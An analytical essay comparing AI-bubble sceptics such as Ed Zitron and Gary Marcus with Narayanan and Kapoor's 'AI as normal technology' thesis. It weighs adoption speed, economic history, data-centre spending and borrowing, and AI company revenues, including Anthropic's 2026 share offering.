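# AI bubble sceptics and "AI as Normal Technology": slow adoption or financial collapse

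## What each side has written, and the doubts they share

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technology companies have spent heavily on generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. Many of their executives expect it to remake the economy within a few years. Two groups of writers doubt this. The bubble camp, whose best-known members are the technology writer Ed Zitron and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that spending on generative AI far exceeds what it can earn and will end in a crash. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call their view "AI as normal technology". They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, powerful but slow to take effect because people and organisations have to change before they can make much use of it.

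Both sides complain about hype, so they are easy to lump together. The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's book, *AI Snake Oil*, also makes their views sound closer to Zitron's than they are.

### "AI Snake Oil" and its target

The phrase dates from 2019, when Narayanan posted slides arguing that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work". The slides went viral, and he and Kapoor, his doctoral student, followed them with a newsletter and then, in 2024, the book. While they were finishing the manuscript, Narayanan told VentureBeat that he had at first been talking almost entirely about predictive AI. Institutions use these systems to make decisions about people by forecasting, for example, whether an applicant will do well in a job or a defendant will reoffend.

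Arvind Narayanan's doubts began with hiring software. In October 2025, on the *Capitalisn't* podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, he described a sales pitch he had come across around 2018. Vendors told personnel departments with perhaps a thousand applications per opening to have each candidate upload a 30-second video. The software would ignore what candidates said about their qualifications and score their body language and facial expressions to predict personality and suitability. Narayanan knew of no way this could work and called the product an elaborate random-number generator. He was puzzled that anyone bought it, but concluded that the buyers had a sensible reason. For jobs like customer service, where they did not much care whom they hired, they wanted an objective-looking way to get from a thousand applications to twenty, and a random-number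 generator does that perfectly well.

The authors think better engineering would not make such products work. Kapoor said in a February 2026 talk for the Internet Archive that it may be impossible for any AI system to correctly predict what will happen to an individual, and that developers often have no evidence that their tools work.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a different view of generative AI, where they thought from the outset that progress was real. Its arrival as a consumer product surprised them, so they gave it a larger share of *AI Snake Oil*. They treat it as a powerful technology that is already useful to many people, though some of the hype about it has got out of hand. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, called the book two books in one and said the title fits only one of them. He suspected that the publisher's marketing department was responsible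 for the title.

### Zitron and Marcus

Zitron began looking into AI in November 2023, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff rallied round Altman in a way that struck Zitron as cultish. He recalled this in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), a podcast conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment. He was unimpressed by the products, then looked into the finances and found that the big public companies talked about AI constantly without disclosing their revenue or losses from it. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an attack on Zitron published by The Argument, dates his first statement of the bubble case to March 2024. That June, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year, and Zitron's doubts turned into something closer to outrage.

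Zitron's case starts with weak products. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work by probability, so a user cannot rely on them to do the same thing twice. Bateman offered a counterexample. When he was newly married, he gave ChatGPT his household's figures and asked whether to file taxes jointly or separately, which neither Google nor his tax software would work out for him. Zitron called this the next generation of search, and a frightening one, since the user cannot trace the answer to an expert. He told Bateman that the models do "somewhat interesting things in some cases" and might be fine if they did not cost five to ten times their revenue. He objects to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on such modest uses.

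Zitron holds that OpenAI spends more on answering users' requests than it takes in, even before it pays for staff or for training new models. Investors cover the gap. He expects that when their money runs short, the model companies will have to charge what their products cost to run, and costs will rise sharply for the start-ups that build on those models. He calls this a "subprime AI crisis". He also thinks that hype has inflated demand and that nobody can check the numbers. When Bateman mentioned corporate customers, Zitron replied that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had announced 300,000 business subscriptions without breaking down the revenue behind them. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025), which he published that July, describes the whole trade as "built on vibes and blind faith", with profits only for consultancies and the chipmaker Nvidia. By June 2026, on the Newcomer Podcast's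 *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of a deliberate con that hides the true cost of their products behind subscription prices.

Bateman asked Zitron whether a person has to think the technology is bad to believe in a bubble. Zitron answered that the finances override any hope one might have for the technology. He is right that the financial argument can stand alone, since a good product can still cost more than it earns, but in practice he also relies on the claim that the technology is bad. He told Bateman that the models had stopped improving and would stay roughly as they were. The models released since have not borne this out, and better models make it harder to argue that demand is mostly hype.

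Marcus thinks language models are real but wildly overrated, and that making them larger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the breadth of human intelligence). He expects AGI to come later, from new ideas, with language models as one tool among several. He also doubts the business case, because he sees no company with a lasting advantage over its rivals. Yet he considers the tools already powerful enough to be dangerous, as he wrote in December 2024 in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*.

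### The normal technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor's main statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They present the sentence "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects. The prediction is that this will stay true for the foreseeable future and that transformative effects will take decades. The prescription is that people can and should stay in control of AI, which does not require drastic policies designed for a superintelligence. They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

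The prediction depends on dividing technological change into stages. *Invention* means developing new methods, such as large language models, that raise what AI can do. *Innovation* means making products from those methods. *Diffusion* means the technology spreading into everyday use by people and organisations. In Ohm's example from his own field, training the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a leap in invention does not carry over directly to the economy.

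In his Internet Archive talk, Kapoor used programming to show why adoption takes time. Models had been able to write code for about three years, he said, before Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made that ability usable by people who are not software engineers. Companies then have to reorganise around the tool, which takes time and a good deal of trial and error. If engineers produce a hundred times more code, somebody has to review it, somebody has to work out what users want, and the firm may need ten times as many product managers. In aviation and nuclear power, the obstacle is reliability. Those industries want systems that work 99.999% of the time, and getting a language model from 90% to that level has proved very hard. Kapoor also said that he no longer writes any code himself. He does not think this contradicts his view that adoption is slow, because he regards software as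 a field that adopts AI quickly, full of people who enjoy automating their own jobs.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys AI, so deployment is the place to act. Narayanan told the hosts of Capitalisn't that it does not matter much to him whether companies develop general-purpose models faster or slower. He would rather debate each use separately. He wants self-driving cars sooner, because road accidents kill about a million people a year, but thinks many other uses should come later.

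Narayanan's hosts, Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean, were not persuaded. Zingales pointed out that some of the friction slowing deployment is regulation, which powerful people in Silicon Valley want to abolish. Narayanan replied that they were not close to succeeding, since nobody can simply do away with malpractice suits or medical device approval, and that if they did succeed, the problem would be more with democracy than with AI. After he left, McLean wondered whether comparing AI to electricity was falsely reassuring. Zingales's objection has some force, because if the limits on speed are partly political, a change in policy could shorten the predicted "decades".

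Narayanan and Kapoor partly grant this. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) calls the thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. They wrote the guide largely to clarify what "normal" means, which is neither mundane nor predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies in their sense, and both had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. Chatbots have already had such effects, as AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed took most observers by surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a disappointing model is no evidence for their view. They add that only people inside the Silicon Valley bubble could consider them sceptics.

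Alongside the guide, they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. Not every critic of AI welcomed the new term. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) treats the word "normal" as a rhetorical move too, and a very different one from "snake oil".

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis, the long causal chain between what AI can do and what happens to society, as a very weak claim, almost a tautology. This makes it hard to disagree with but also hard to test, because a long chain is compatible with nearly any speed. Evidence can contradict the timescale, though. The one development they say could upset it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. In 2025 they argued that this would not remove obstacles outside the technology, and admitted only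 in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 the exception was in the opening argument of a conference keynote, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which says the framework is correct unless and until there is such a discontinuity. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, included the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things on which society needs evidence. They still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

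### Three labels for three sceptics

In February 2026 the podcast The Last Invention, which covers the race to AGI, featured Zitron, Marcus and Narayanan in one episode, *The AI Skeptics*. The producers assigned each to a camp. Zitron represented "AI Is Grift", the view that AI is an industry con. Marcus represented "Wrong Path", the view that language models cannot reach AGI without new ideas. That label is close to his own wording in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), which Hoffmann quotes in *'Not on the Best Path'*: "we are not on the best path right now, either technically or morally". Narayanan represented "AI as Normal Technology".

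This improved on an earlier attempt by the journalist Casey Newton, who in December 2024 divided the field into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and "sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, rejected Newton's scheme as wrong about almost everything. Marcus, whom Newton had associated with "fake", objected that he thought AI was real, overrated and dangerous.

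The three-way sorting needs care because one person could accept all three labels. "Grift" is about the sellers' motives, "wrong path" is about what language models can become, and "normal technology" is about how fast a society absorbs the technology it has. The interviewees do share some views. Zitron credits Marcus with spotting the diminishing returns of language models early, and Narayanan told Capitalisn't that AI agents were many scientific breakthroughs away from the flexibility of human intelligence. They disagree more sharply about money. Zitron expects a collapse and Marcus writes of valuations falling, whereas Narayanan, asked whether there was a bubble, said he did not know.

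Neither side appears to have commented directly on the other. Marcus's 2024 list of fifteen fellow critics of language models included Zitron but not Narayanan or Kapoor. Any comparison therefore rests on separate statements made to different audiences, and where the two sides appear to agree, they may be saying similar things for different reasons.

### Doubts in common

The two sides overlap most clearly on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to measure their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the questions might have been in the model's training data, and that an exam designed for people means little when a machine takes it. They often point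 out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argued more specifically that the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are far harder to measure in a standardised format.

Narayanan's favourite illustration is DoNotPay, a company that began by helping people dispute parking tickets and then announced a "robot lawyer". It offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would wear earphones before the US Supreme Court and argue a case by repeating the software's output. The offer was a stunt, because the Court does not allow electronic devices. The robot lawyer did not exist, and the Federal Trade Commission later brought a complaint over the company's claims. Narayanan thinks people believed the claims because of company hype and press reports that treat results on tests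 like the bar exam as evidence of usefulness in real legal work.

Marcus makes a similar point about training data. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of questions that defeated GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Later models answer those questions correctly, but the examples are presumably now in their training data, and Marcus maintains that the underlying weaknesses, for instance in physical reasoning, remain. Zitron tends to focus on how the models perform in use rather than on tests. He told Bateman about a friend, a nuclear health and safety physicist, who asked an early version of ChatGPT how to put out certain chemical fires and several times got instructions that would have caused an explosion.

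These points concern what a test score proves, which is a narrower question than what the models can do. Tests can also improve, and Narayanan himself praised GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark on which paid experts grade the kind of work professionals produce, at thousands of times the cost of automatic scoring. McLean later noted that in 15 months models had gone from barely credible on GDPval to matching lawyers almost half the time, though only on written work. By the autumn of 2025, the bar exam argument was already a poor reason to think that AI could not do legal work.

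A second suspicion is that talk of imminent AGI suits companies that need capital. The two sides differ more on this than they first seem to. Zitron told The Last Invention that "AI" is a marketing term for whatever companies can raise investment for. He dismissed even the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about AI's dangers, as a form of advertising. Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, a hostile commentary that quotes these remarks, cites private emails from 2017 in which OpenAI's founders voiced the same fears. The emails are decent evidence that the founders were sincere, although people can sincerely hold beliefs that also benefit them financially.

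Narayanan and Kapoor make a milder charge. They think the industry's talk is self-serving, but they don't call it a con. Kapoor said that the industry is all too happy to announce that a new model will transform the world, and tends to ignore the deployment that would have to happen first. Narayanan observed that companies put far more effort into making chatbots engaging than into making AI useful to science, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are building AGI to cure cancer.

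Both sides also blame the press. Narayanan holds reporters partly responsible for people mistaking AI's exam results for legal skill. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kapoor for the Internet Archive, recalled a lawyer misled in this way, who filed a brief written by AI in 2023 and told the judge he had seen all the headlines about how good it was. Zitron complains that critics must constantly prove themselves while "optimists" don't have to. Marcus faults Newton for switching between "AI" and "generative AI", which gives chatbots credit for the achievements of specialised scientific systems. Narayanan made a similar point to VentureBeat, saying that anyone who tells people how to think about all types of AI at once is oversimplifying. The criticism goes too far if it is aimed at the press in general, since Zitron's own turning point was a news report on OpenAI's losses.

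## What economic history says about slow adoption and crashes

Zitron and Narayanan mostly answer different questions. Zitron asks whether the people now paying for AI will get their money back, while Narayanan asks how fast a useful technology spreads. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, also separates these questions. Answering yes or no to each gives four combinations.

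Some people answer yes to both questions. According to *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds that AI's business fundamentals are real and that current prices reflect them, though the firm has commercial reasons to think so. Zitron answers no to both. The financial writer Satyajit Das takes a similar position in *Unbearable Lightness of the AI Bubble* (2025), where he doubts the technology as well as the finances. Marcus is also close to this position, although he thinks the tools are more powerful than Zitron does.

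Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, expects the technology to succeed and many of its investors to lose money. In March 2026, on The Ringer's podcast episode *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, he called AI "an incredibly important technology" and said that calling the investment a bubble is very different from saying that language models don't work. Goswami similarly calls AI a "productive bubble", one whose infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that paid for it.

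Nobody argues for the remaining combination, a technology that does not work but makes money for its vendors. It does happen, though, and the hiring software that Narayanan criticised is an example.

Narayanan fits only half of this scheme, because he thinks the technology will spread but has no firm view on the investors. Investors' risks also depend on which part of the industry they fund. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that if most of the profit goes to firms that control computing power, data and access to customers, companies building AI applications could be overvalued even if AI succeeds. *Understanding the AI Bubble*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead says that applications receive too little investment and that there may be a bubble in the infrastructure for training models.

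### Why timing matters to investors

On Capitalisn't, Zingales asked Narayanan whether AI was in a bubble, since railways, electricity and the internet had each brought one. Narayanan said he didn't know, but thought it quite possible that the hopes behind the investment "correspond to real potential" but would not come true within the two or three years that matter to investors, especially as GPUs, the chips that run AI, lose their value so quickly. He said a bubble could burst, but that over the next couple of decades or so people could gradually find productive uses for many of the applications behind the current excitement. He said this would be very similar to the dot-com crash, because much of what people hoped to do online in the 1990s was premature then and is ordinary now. He also saw "lots of differences" from the dot-com bubble, but did not list them.

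This explains how people could be right about a technology and still lose their money on it, but it doesn't help much in predicting a crash, because it is consistent with either outcome.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years. In the first year, it makes an operating profit of $5 billion before counting the cost of the chips. Its profit in later years depends on how fast customers adopt the product. This example ignores the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere.

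| Growth in profit (figures in $ billion) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 45.2 |
| Doubling every year | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 155 |

At 30% growth the chips return about $45 billion, so the company loses more than half its money even though its profit is growing quickly. If that growth continues, a second set of chips bought at the same price would return about $168 billion over years six to ten, so whoever paid for it would make a good profit. In year 13, when the business is on its third set, annual profit would exceed $116 billion.

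If profit doubles every year instead, the first set returns $155 billion. The break-even growth rate is about 73% a year. The price matters as much as the growth rate. If the company had spent $30 billion to earn the same profits, it would have made money even at 30% growth. Slow diffusion therefore causes a crash only when investors have paid prices that assume fast diffusion.

To predict a crash, someone who accepts the normal technology thesis also needs evidence that investors have overpaid. A crash would not show that the technology was useless.

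Goswami uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off, to explain why sensible companies would overpay. Falling behind in AI could destroy a large firm, while spending too much only costs it money, so each firm spends heavily and together they build too much. This account doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest, unlike Zitron's, in which the leading companies are running a con.

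### Electricity, railways and fibre

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is electricity. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used the electrification of factories to show that diffusion requires changes to organisations and business models. Electric power went on sale in 1882, and most of the basic technology was in place by the early 1890s. But according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, electricity supplied only 5% of all power in 1900, then 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came once they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. Steam had been slow too. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830 because the industries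 using it were at first a small part of the economy.

A factory in 1900 had to install wiring and motors to use electricity, whereas anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that new AI capabilities now reach users instantly and that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster. But they insist that "deployment is not diffusion", because the slow work of adapting still lies ahead. As an example of how long adapting can take, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

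The factory figures are good evidence that a major technology can take forty years to spread, but they do not show whether the people who financed the power stations made money. The railways are better evidence on how investors fared.

By Goswami's account, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s drew in capital on a scale similar to today's AI investment, relative to the size of the economy. Kedrosky, who prefers the American comparison, told The Ringer that roughly half the track laid in the United States in the peak building periods of the mid-nineteenth century was eventually abandoned. The building also led, he said, to a series of financial crashes from 1873 into the 1880s that put many companies and banks out of business. Even so, by 1900 railways made up about 60% of the value of the American stock market. Builders had tolerated losses because each hoped to be among the few survivors.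 Kedrosky hears the same reasoning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects perhaps one to three AI companies to remain.

The 60% figure shows that railways became a huge business, but the early investors may not have been repaid, because the companies that survived to 1900 were not necessarily the ones they had funded.

The dot-com crash is the closest precedent in time and the one Narayanan chose. According to Goswami, the Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, rose 572% between January 1995 and March 2000 and then fell 78% by October 2002. Someone who bought at the peak had lost nearly four-fifths of their money by then, while someone who made the same bet on the internet in January 1995 was still almost 50% ahead because they had bought at a much lower price.

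Telephone companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable in the United States, and at the peak 85–95% of it was "dark", meaning unused. Demand took about a decade to catch up. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt, but their cable stayed in the ground. By 2003 bandwidth was cheap enough for companies to build businesses on it that they could not have afforded before. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, the economist Paul Krugman says that the fibre-optic future advertised by the telephone company Qwest in the 1990s "all came true, except, not for Qwest."

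The same period shows that someone can be right that prices are too high without knowing when they will fall. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in 1996. Goswami thinks he was broadly right, but investors who sold at once missed more than three further years of rising prices. That uncertainty about timing also applies to Zitron, who has been making his case since March 2024.

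Goswami points out a difference between the dot-com and AI booms that Narayanan left unnamed. Most dot-com companies had little or no revenue, while Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are profitable and have funded much of their AI spending from other businesses, so a bad bet on AI need not bankrupt them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital, so Goswami compares them with the telephone companies that borrowed to lay fibre. The difference between the booms will shrink if the four profitable companies also have to borrow, which Goswami thought they were close to doing.

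The economist Carlota Perez drew a general pattern from cases like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). During the "installation period" of a technological revolution, investors fund far more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. A crash follows, and the technology then spreads through the economy over a longer period, partly using what was built during the bubble. Narayanan's scenario follows the same sequence, although he did not mention Perez.

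Perez's pattern fits the railways and the internet well, but its use as a guide to AI is limited because she studied only technologies that eventually succeeded, which excludes bubbles in technologies that never spread. Goswami compares AI with cryptocurrency, where speculative trading at the height of the boom exceeded the underlying economic activity by an estimated 1,000 to one. AI already has far more real use than cryptocurrency had then, which is a better reason than Perez's pattern to expect it to outlive a crash.

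The gains from AI may also be smaller than people hope, which could disappoint even patient investors. Krugman considers electrification a good precedent, since it helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But he gives equal weight to the fact that the productivity boom that eventually came from information technology faded disappointingly early.

Some investors take comfort from this history. Steve Jang of the venture firm Kindred Ventures told a conference that AI is probably a bubble but that "bubbles are good for innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Kedrosky finds this attitude patronising. He told Krugman that "it has always worked out before" is an argument from faith, and that AI spending and borrowing have reached a scale at which governments normally operate. A technology can also keep spreading through a crash without protecting people from the crash's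 effects. Zingales said that mass production spread through American industry during the Great Depression, with massive gains in productivity and a great many people out of work.

### What chips leave behind

The bubble camp has a good reply to the fibre story, which is that chips do not last. Kedrosky told Krugman that "a data center full of GPUs is like a warehouse full of bananas." He says that many chips wear out before better ones make them obsolete. Training a model means running chips at full capacity day and night, and the heat damages them. Answering users' requests puts less strain on them.

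He put the average time to failure at about two and a half years and said that a chip should fail every three or four hours in a centre with 10,000 or 20,000 of them. The two figures don't quite match, since at that average 10,000 chips would have a failure about every two hours, but both imply that chips wear out far sooner than cable or track.

The industry replies that the lasting asset is the "powered shell", a building with electricity and cooling into which the owner can put new chips. Kedrosky says this ignores the problem, because chips account for 60–70% of a data centre's cost. Even an owner who got everything else for free would still have to pay most of that cost.

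He is right about cost, and this strengthens the financial case for a crash, because chips, unlike fibre, would not last if customers took ten years to arrive. In the invented example, chips that lasted eight years instead of five would have returned about $119 billion at 30% growth, turning a heavy loss into a profit.

The short life of chips is a weaker objection to the idea that AI would keep spreading after a crash. Narayanan had already given it as a reason why investors might lose money. After 2002, new internet companies used cable that bankrupt firms had paid for. After an AI crash, companies could buy chips cheaply for a few years and buildings for longer, but then they would have to buy new chips at full price. They would also inherit software and trained models, which do not wear out, and the knowledge of how to use them. The recovery would therefore cost new companies more than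 the internet's did, and it would be slower if lenders had become wary.

Kedrosky also told Krugman in December 2025 that language models had nearly reached a dead end in most fields other than software. Later models have not supported that claim, but his argument about the bubble still stands because it never depended on the technology being poor. The journalist Derek Thompson, who hosted Kedrosky on his podcast, found that argument completely convincing in September 2025. By March 2026 Thompson was less sure, mainly because of the rise of AI agents. The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic were also growing fast, which is the right kind of evidence for changing one's mind, since investors have paid for fast growth.

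### Is the bubble the exceptional part?

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow directly combines the two camps. "The exceptional part of AI isn't the technology, it's the bubble," he wrote in *Three more AI psychoses*, a March 2026 post on his blog Pluralistic, with a link to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. He knows thoughtful programmers who use AI as one more plug-in and like it moderately well, and he thinks denying their experience is absurd. He also thinks critics who describe AI as uniquely wicked help the industry, because investors will keep funding it only while they believe that AI is unlike anything before it.

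Doctorow criticises the finances of AI as harshly as Zitron does. He argues that the web also lost money for years, but each new user brought it closer to profit, whereas each new user of AI adds to the losses. This claim can only be checked against the companies' accounts. If he is right, faster adoption would increase the losses, and the invented example above would not apply, because it assumes that profit grows with use.

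It is odd to call the bubble "exceptional", however, because according to Kedrosky every building boom of this kind in modern times has ended in a crash. Doctorow himself wrote earlier, in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), that AI had "all the hallmarks of a classic tech bubble", and he divided such bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that leave nothing. His later position makes more sense as a claim about the size of the losses than about the existence of a bubble.

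Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, attributes nearly the opposite view to Narayanan and Kapoor. He credits them with pointing out that new technologies normally create bubbles, monopolies or both, and gives railways, Standard Oil and AT&T as examples. That follows naturally from their way of thinking, but it looks more like Thompson's gloss than their own claim. The introduction to their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which outlines all four of its parts, does not mention investment bubbles. Neither does their later guide, which uses the word "bubble" only to describe Silicon Valley's insularity. Even if new technologies normally create bubbles, it doesn't follow that there is one now.

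## What company accounts, markets and adoption surveys show

Whether AI is in a bubble now depends on how much companies spend on it, how much they earn from it and how long investors will cover the difference. Company accounts are the best evidence, but they only cover the past. Share prices reflect what buyers expect and are high in both bubbles and sound booms, so a high price can't show which one this is until the earnings arrive. Adoption surveys test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI spreads slowly, but they are only indirect evidence about a crash.

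### Spending and borrowing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on chips, data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put their 2026 plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

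Profits no longer comfortably cover this spending. According to figures in the programmer Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made a combined operating profit of about $200 billion in the first half of 2026. The three plan to spend up to $520 billion over the full year. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta already had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Goswami found it somewhat reassuring that these companies could pay for AI out of their other earnings, but these figures weaken that reassurance.

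They borrow the rest. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports estimates that the Bank of England published on 26 November. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds from financially solid companies. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

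Bonds are easier to count than cloud companies' other commitments. A cloud company can also have a separate legal entity borrow the money and build the data centre, then promise to lease the building or guarantee the debt. The debt stays off the cloud company's balance sheet, but the company may still have to pay. The Bank puts the total of debts and such commitments at more than $4 trillion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth and does not predict a crash, but it worries that the borrowing has tied so many institutions together that trouble in one place would spread. It also thinks the demand for capital may be pushing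 up interest rates around the world, in which case people with no stake in AI are already paying more to borrow.

### Revenue, losses and Anthropic's share offering

Revenue has grown very fast too. OpenAI said its revenue was $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 and $2 billion a month by the end of March 2026, when it announced that it had raised $122 billion. Anthropic's monthly revenue rose from $700 million in December 2025 to between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion in April 2026, according to figures that Zitron quoted in order to question them. Their combined revenue was running at a little over $50 billion a year.

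Derek Thompson had believed AI was a bubble because he thought spending was rising faster than revenue could. Revenue growth after the release of new AI agents in late 2025 weakened that belief. In March 2026 he wrote in his newsletter that Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months and that OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualised revenue every week. Stripe, which processes payments for thousands of companies, said AI firms were growing faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

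However, this growth starts from a low base. If two-thirds of the $740 billion goes on chips that last five years, those chips alone would lose about $100 billion of value a year. The companies plan to buy more next year. Cloud companies have AI income of their own, so revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic does not have to cover all of this spending, but AI revenue at those two companies or elsewhere still has to grow several times over to cover it.

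Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to covering its own costs. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, yet it lost $42 billion that year, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. That loss may include accounting charges that use no cash, but Tangermann does not break it down. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish accounts.

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first company devoted entirely to AI to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares were priced at $83 and closed just above $97 on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day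 of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, and Tangermann valued the company at about $1.3 trillion. The Associated Press put it at $1.75 trillion, perhaps because it counted shares that the others left out.

Anthropic's share price had fallen below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to an article with a headline about OpenAI's "reportedly stagnating" revenue growth. A company's long-run prospects rarely change that much in two weeks, so neither camp should use Anthropic's share price as evidence.

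Zitron expects a "subprime AI crisis" once investors' money runs short. The offering raised $81 billion for one of those companies, so the money has not run short yet, though a company that loses tens of billions a year can spend all of that.

### Zitron's claims about the accounts

Zitron says that ChatGPT subscriptions, like every product built on language models, are "deeply unprofitable". He cites users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, who used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan. An article in The Argument compares them with the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, who cost more than they pay while the typical guest is profitable. It describes an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which concluded that OpenAI made money running its GPT-5 model, but not enough to recover the cost of training it before the next model replaced it.

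If Epoch AI is right, Zitron is right that OpenAI loses money overall but wrong that it loses money on answering requests. A company that loses money on every request loses more as it grows, while one that earns something on each request could recover its training costs by selling more or by replacing its models less often. Competition makes it hard to replace models less often, since a company that does so may lose customers to a rival.

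Zitron's claims about demand are less well supported. He wrote that he had looked hard for businesses "doing stuff with Claude", Anthropic's model, and found little except announcements of vague partnerships. The Argument points out that Amazon's customer service bot runs on Claude, and that about 30% of the 500 largest American companies have contracts with a leading AI start-up. According to the blog post *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, he told Vanity Fair in 2026 that language models were probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the financial excess. OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed that level by April.

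One possible answer is his suspicion that Silicon Valley is "effectively subsidizing Anthropic" by using its products to no purpose. Some AI customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money and would spend less in a crash. Nobody can judge how much this matters without knowing what share of revenue comes from them.

Zitron's most serious charge is that the companies misstate their revenue. He compared OpenAI with FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange, and said he would bet that OpenAI counts free usage as sales, though he conceded that he had no proof. He also tried to reconstruct Anthropic's 2025 revenue from its public statements and got $3.6 billion, which he found suspiciously low. Luu recounts that the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that Zitron had left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated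 two months in the autumn as one. Once Lee corrected the dates, the discrepancy disappeared.

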